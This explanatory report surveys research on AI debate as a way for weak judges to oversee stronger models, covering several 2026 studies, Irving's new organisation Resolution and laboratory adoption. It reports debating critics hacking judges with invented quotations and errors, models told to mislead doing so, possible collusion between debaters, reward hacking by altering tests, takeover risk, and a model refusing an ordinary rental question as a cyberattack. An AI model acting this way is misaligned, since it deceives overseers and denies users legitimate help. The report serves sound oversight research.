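Debate can improve the reward only if the judge learns something from the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measures when this happens. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, and Goyal is independent. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the work, and the AI company Thinking Machines gave computing credits.

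Each debate paired stronger debaters with a weaker judge from the same model family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. The judge decided whether a solution to a programming, logic or mathematics problem was correct. The performance measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepts every solution from a model that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

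In the researchers' version of consultancy, the model defended its own solution, as in one of DeepMind's 2024 tests. On code and logic, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points, mostly by helping judges reject wrong solutions. This is more valuable for training than helping them accept correct ones. After the researchers added mathematics in June, debate won in five of eight pairings.

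*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the accompanying paper, identifies two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts examined after a consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. Debate didn't help it on programming problems. With only five pairings, these conditions are still a hypothesis that fits the data.

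One of the mathematics successes depends on the choice of comparison. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the solution. Consultancy made this judge worse, while debate left its score almost unchanged. Reading only the solution is also the closest match to DeepMind's training runs without Bob.

Julian Michael, who had led the NYU study of human debaters, objected that the method sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the solution. He also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. They responded to the second by recalculating their results with other measures and still found gains, including a 7.6-point gain in plain accuracy for the larger Qwen pair on programming problems.

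Michael's first objection limits what the study implies for training. Much of the benefit came from the critic's opinion, which a judge can use only if it varies with the truth. In DeepMind's game, training removed this information because Bob stopped conceding when Alice was right, so the judge had to rely on the content of his objections.

This difference may also explain the mixed results on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time, and DeepMind's normal judge didn't benefit from them either. DeepMind's researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy almost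 back to its level with the normal judge. Alice also used questionable tactics in her replies, writing in capital letters and accusing Bob of misconduct. Rebuttals seem most useful when the critic is making things up and the judge can't notice without help.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou, both at Harvard University, tried to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They started with copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and used questions about the long QuALITY stories. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human who checks the last claim.

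The estimator's reward for each subclaim was −(y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate of 0.9 for a false subclaim gives a reward of −0.81, and an estimate of 0.5 always gives −0.25. The prover received a higher reward for finding subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers. In the original protocol, by contrast, the estimator loses what the prover gains, and each debate requires only one human verdict.

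Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%. A model with eight billion parameters did no better after four days of training.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and write that the players converged to degenerate strategies. But their measurements show that the prover hardly changed from the original model. It updated only once every five rounds, so a run of 100 rounds gave it about 20 updates, and a penalty discouraged it from changing much. The experiment shows that very small models don't learn this game quickly. It didn't test what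 they would do after learning it, and it never reached the deep arguments in which obfuscation could arise. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates as limitations.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Affiliation and support | Debaters | Judge | Tasks | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Hard competition mathematics | One network trained in both roles | Accuracy stayed near a higher peak, but the critic needed a word limit |
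| Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau | MATS | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Easier competition mathematics | One model trained in both roles | Better proposals, but the judge rejected more correct ones |
| Arcadia Alignment | Arcadia Alignment and outside collaborators | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B | Code, formal proofs, puzzles | Selection among samples, no training | More turns usually helped; a stronger critic added nothing measurable |
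| Elasky and colleagues | Palaestra Research; Coefficient Giving, Thinking Machines | Claude, Gemini, Qwen and gpt-oss | Weaker model of the same family | Code, logic, mathematics | No training | Better verdicts than consultancy in 5 of 8 pairings |
| Guan and Hou | Harvard University; no funder named | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Questions about long stories | Prover and estimator trained separately | No clear learning |

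The judge's strength explains some of the differences. When the MATS team used the Qwen model as its own judge, the judge was nearly perfect at the start, and debate had no visible advantage over training without a critic. DeepMind's judge made enough mistakes for Alice to exploit, so there was exploitation for a critic to prevent. A judge too weak to check an objection will believe a dishonest critic.

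The gap between judge and debater can also change during training. DeepMind's debater began at about the judge's level and then surpassed it. If a critic has to be better than the judge to be useful, as Elasky and colleagues found, Bob should become more useful as training continues. This fits the finding that debate's main benefit appeared during training, and it suggests that a test of untrained models could miss that benefit.

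The MATS runs lasted about 100 steps, and accuracy rose throughout, even without a critic. DeepMind's single-player run also improved at first but later declined. The MATS runs may have ended too early to show the same decline, in which case their results would understate the benefit of a critic.

Who speaks last in a debate is more informative than the number of rounds. DeepMind's three-turn game, which helped a weak judge, ends with Alice, who can answer false objections. The MATS team's longer game ends with the critic, who can make an accusation that nobody answers, and it produced the worst judge hacking in that team's study.

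### Tasks without checkable answers

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are interested in using debate to train models on what they call fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research, good writing and maintainable code. Laboratories don't need debate for competition mathematics, because a program can check the answers. They argue that developers will have to use AI judges for fuzzy tasks, because no program can score them and people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens. They envision today's models judging the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

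Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect debate to help with alignment by preventing mistakes in the reward. If a coding model is rewarded for altering the tests it is supposed to pass, it may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic could point out the altered tests before the judge rewards the model. They consider preventing such mistakes more important than using debate to train models specifically on honesty.

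None of this has been tested on fuzzy tasks, which have no definite answer. The paper calls transfer to such tasks the most critical open question and warns that persuasive or flattering arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones there. Even in mathematics, Bob had trouble using his ability to assess Alice's answers to guide the judge. He learned to classify her answers reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too unlikely to change its verdict.

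The researchers also tried a test of misaligned players, though a mild one, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal learned in training. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, sometimes writing that she was supposed to. Training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But when they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors until the end. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate assumes both players are trying to win, so models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

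### The distance to production training

DeepMind's experiment comes closest to production training. It updated all of a capable model's parameters, used a plausible judge and ran long enough for reward hacking to appear. By comparison, a full run by the MATS team cost about $250. But DeepMind's experiment covered only one subject, in which every problem has a short final answer, and neither the paper nor the post reports using debate on a model that Google has released.

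The judge also ruled only on whether that final answer was right. Alice's answer could be correct even if Bob found a flaw in her reasoning, and the judge might have to solve the problem again to find out. Debate was supposed to spare the judge this work by reducing a large question to a small one.

Kenton and colleagues describe the drawbacks of debate in relative terms. Debate takes more training steps to reach peak performance, and the two roles may interfere with each other because they share one network. Separate networks would double the memory needed. The second player also makes the software more complicated and the training harder to manage.

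Rules such as the word limit would be harder to choose on a fuzzy task, where there are no known answers to check results against. A developer could still see that Bob was winning almost every debate, but would find it much harder to notice a moderately dishonest critic slowly making Alice's work worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models on such tasks and checking the results with a stronger AI judge that is kept out of the training. This would show whether debate satisfies a better judge, though that judge might share some of the weaker one's mistakes.

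## Debate's researchers and the laboratories at the end of 2026

In May 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving. He gave family reasons, called the institute his favourite job to date and said he would stay on as an adviser. He later told 80,000 Hours that being back in the United States was better for his partner, and that he could do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither this move nor his earlier one from DeepMind to the institute followed from a result about debate.

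By then debate was a small part of his job. When he started at the institute, he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's other research teams.

In June Irving launched Sequent, a non-profit research organization based in Berkeley. Two weeks later he renamed it Resolution, because a friend had started a company called Sequent about a month before he launched his. Three of the founders, Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from the UK AI Security Institute. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

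The institute's alignment team lost Irving and Pfau, two of the four people who wrote its 2025 agenda. The other two, Benjamin Hilton and Marie Buhl, are not among Resolution's founders, but the launch post says that more of the team's researchers are joining, without naming them. In August 2026 UK AISI's page for the Alignment Project still offered grant holders the support of its alignment team, though the page may have been out of date. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set the institute up, was taking over that month from an interim director. It is unclear how many people remain on the alignment team or whether they still work on debate.

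### One bet among several

When the institute's team began, Buhl and colleagues wrote that it aimed to "dramatically scale up" research on debate for superintelligent systems. A year later, Resolution's launch post listed five areas of research:

- scalable oversight
- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which try to explain what models know and to estimate the chance of rare behaviour
- game theory
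- personas, the consistent patterns of traits in a model's behaviour

The list includes debate and amplification as examples of scalable oversight. The founders say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, but they hope that a partial success in one area will fill a gap in another. For instance, researchers might use learning theory to find when in training a developer can most easily influence a model, then use scalable oversight to work out what to reward at that point.

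In 2025 Irving had already described the Alignment Project as a set of bets, so this was more a change of emphasis than a sudden loss of confidence. When 80,000 Hours asked which technique he would bet on, he named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight.

Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning and decision-making. The team will work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, according to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The member who wrote the post thinks most safety research, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying it a higher priority.

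Irving also told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments, and that he had not fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in a paper he had co-written a year before the interview, lets an honest debater win only with a stable argument. Like Barnes and Christiano in 2020, he expects the problem to affect amplification too. He thinks it could also affect constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on AI judgements guided by written principles, once models do work that people can't reliably supervise.

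### Equilibria that training may not reach

Resolution's launch post says that a method like debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. Each small step of training improves a player against its current opponent, but these steps may never lead to the equilibrium.

This can happen even in a game with two numbers. Alice chooses x and wants the product xy to be as large as possible. Bob chooses y and wants it to be as small as possible. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither can gain by changing alone. Suppose they start somewhere else and both adjust at the same time, in the direction that helps them:

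x → x + 0.1y

y → y − 0.1x

Although both players make a sensible adjustment at every step, they circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. Each step multiplies x² + y², the square of their distance from the equilibrium, by 1.01, so after 100 steps they are about 64% further away than when they started.

Mathematicians know how to change the steps so that this small game reaches its equilibrium. According to the launch post, guarantees of safe behaviour exist for some simple reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to make assumptions about training, prove that a method is safe under them, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't plan to prove a guarantee for neural networks themselves.

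DeepMind's 2026 experiment is somewhat encouraging, because the researchers saw no clear cycles. But the critic settled into overstated attacks on the other player's solutions, so a stable result need not be the honest play that the theory describes. Resolution hopes that learning theory and game theory will predict which equilibria a training method reaches. Such predictions for debate would address a gap that UK AISI's safety case left open.

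### Irving's change of mind about laboratories

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise the government. Most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better in an AI company, which had the most capable models and enough computing power to train them. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this view "a bad take". He now thinks safety teams in companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, which he attributes to a preference for work that a company is best placed to do, their culture and some groupthink.

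He still thinks some work is easiest inside a company, and his examples are full-scale reinforcement learning and full access to the internals of the most advanced models. His change of mind strengthens the case for studying debate outside companies, but training a released model by debate would be full-scale reinforcement learning, and only a company could do it.

Resolution's funding also excludes "large training runs", according to its announcement. The $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving pays for researchers, AI assistance with their work, and small and medium-sized experiments. It consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, and it took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

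Resolution will therefore have to persuade companies to use what it finds. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the organisation might show, with a proof or a small experiment, that one oversight method fails at a particular obstacle and another doesn't. A company could then try the better method on its own systems, where it would probably need more tuning. According to the launch post, no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models, and doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult.

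Resolution plans to speed up its research by having AI systems do much of it. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. But someone still has to choose the right definitions and decide which theorems matter, and mistakes in these choices are hard to catch. Resolution acknowledges this in its launch post, citing *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in which Irving's former colleagues warned of convincing but wrong safety research. Debate is meant to help supervise such work, but Resolution needs AI assistance before it has a proven way to check all of it.

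The founders also considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to its models and security. They stayed independent partly because they thought that if they found only obstacles, they could warn people more loudly from outside. They also worried that a company would draw them into urgent work on current models.

People at the companies have welcomed outside research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 461* that better alignment techniques are needed before AI systems start to improve themselves, and that independence would let a group like Irving's raise the alarm. In the UK government's announcement of OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. Neither promised that their company would use the results.

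Irving thinks many safety researchers should leave AI companies for governments or non-profits, although he thinks it would be bad if they all left at once. Companies already employ a lot of them, so he expects one more to add less there than elsewhere. He extends this advice to researchers who are the only people in their company pursuing an important idea, because they have broad knowledge that governments need and the company would probably make up for some of the lost work.

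This answer is less convincing for debate. Few people have trained capable models using debate, and the team that has made the most progress works at Google DeepMind. If several of its members took Irving's advice, the company might have nobody left to argue for using debate in Gemini.

### What rewards released models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card uses much the same words. This description does not specify what determines the reward, which could be a program that checks answers, a model that grades them, or a debate.

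Irving believes that laboratories have used AI judges in training since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though he said he didn't know for certain because he had not worked at a laboratory in that period. In the method he described, a model judges the result of a task. This works for some tasks that no program can score, but it eventually breaks down.

In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", a language model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers. Some readers connected it with OpenAI's gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The technical details were not public, and the reports could be wrong about how the system worked or what OpenAI used it for.

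If the reports are right, the universal verifier resembles the runs in which DeepMind trained a model against a judge, with no opponent. Consulting sources would make the judge harder to fool on questions of fact. It might help less with long chains of reasoning or judgements of taste, where there may be nothing to look up.

The evidence for critics is firmer, since OpenAI itself had announced that models like CriticGPT would help ChatGPT's raters. But unlike a debater, CriticGPT did not compete with the model that wrote the answer.

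None of this evidence shows whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic has trained a released model with debate, and a company can use a method without announcing it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* predicts that laboratories are "increasingly likely" to train with methods like debate as tasks become too hard to supervise directly.

### The case for adding an opponent

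Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind have given a reason why a laboratory might want debate. After their experiment, they suspect that a model under strong training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training, such as an opponent, prevents this.

Irving makes a similar point with Go. A program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. He says his own game also gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents.

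If DeepMind's suspicion is correct, a better judge would only delay the problem, and a laboratory that already trains models against AI graders would have a reason to add a critic that keeps learning. But the suspicion comes from experiments with one family of models on one subject, and a laboratory might be able to replace or retrain its grader whenever a model began to exploit it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton think a company could also use debate after training, by occasionally running a full debate about a model's work to catch bad behaviour. They think this would work best with models already trained to debate.

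### Why laboratories might do without it

DeepMind's researchers still have to stop the critic from hacking the judge. Irving adds that current models become less accurate after a couple of turns of useful exchange, while people can argue for hours. The published training experiments don't settle whether he is right, because DeepMind's and the MATS team's games lasted no more than four turns. If he is, laboratories can't yet get the benefits that the theory predicts from long debates, but they can still use short ones like those DeepMind tested.

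Another possible reason is that a laboratory's leaders expect good behaviour to generalise without debate. Irving recalled disagreeing about this with Amodei, his co-author on the 2018 paper, when both were at OpenAI. In his account, Amodei thought that a model trained on a lot of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. If Amodei was right, Anthropic, which he now runs, has less need for a method of supervising models more capable than humans. This is only Irving's memory of a conversation in 2018 or 2019, and he did not say that Amodei's view had led Anthropic to reject debate.

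Irving's distrust comes partly from Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 chatbot. His team had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer objected that a much more capable model would surely generalise better. Irving replied that he had recently asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it had treated the question as a possible cyberattack. Both examples show that models can generalise badly, but they are weak evidence of how a superintelligent one would behave.

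He also thinks laboratories neglect theory because machine learning researchers have decades of evidence that trying things and keeping what works leads to better models. According to Irving, the companies used to dismiss alignment theory and now say they want to do it, but still do very little. This might explain why they would choose whichever form of AI supervision gives the best results today, even if nobody can say whether it will keep working.

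Irving objects that trial and error is safer for capabilities than for alignment. A company that trains a weak model by mistake can notice and try again, but it may not get another try if the mistake produces a very capable model that wants to take over. In his example, each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. A company could recover from any number of weak models, but it would have only about a one in three chance of getting through five generations without the other kind of failure. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends on superintelligent models failing in ways that weaker ones don't reveal. Laboratories are more confident than Irving that they will notice problems in advance.

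Even a laboratory that agreed with Irving might not want to adopt a safer method, because he thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. He said a slowdown of two to ten times would be serious but not fatal. He was not talking about debate in particular, but debate could plausibly fall within that range, since DeepMind used about half of its training data on the critic. Irving said a company racing its competitors would find such a slowdown hard to accept, but that even a little pressure from governments to coordinate could be enough to change that.
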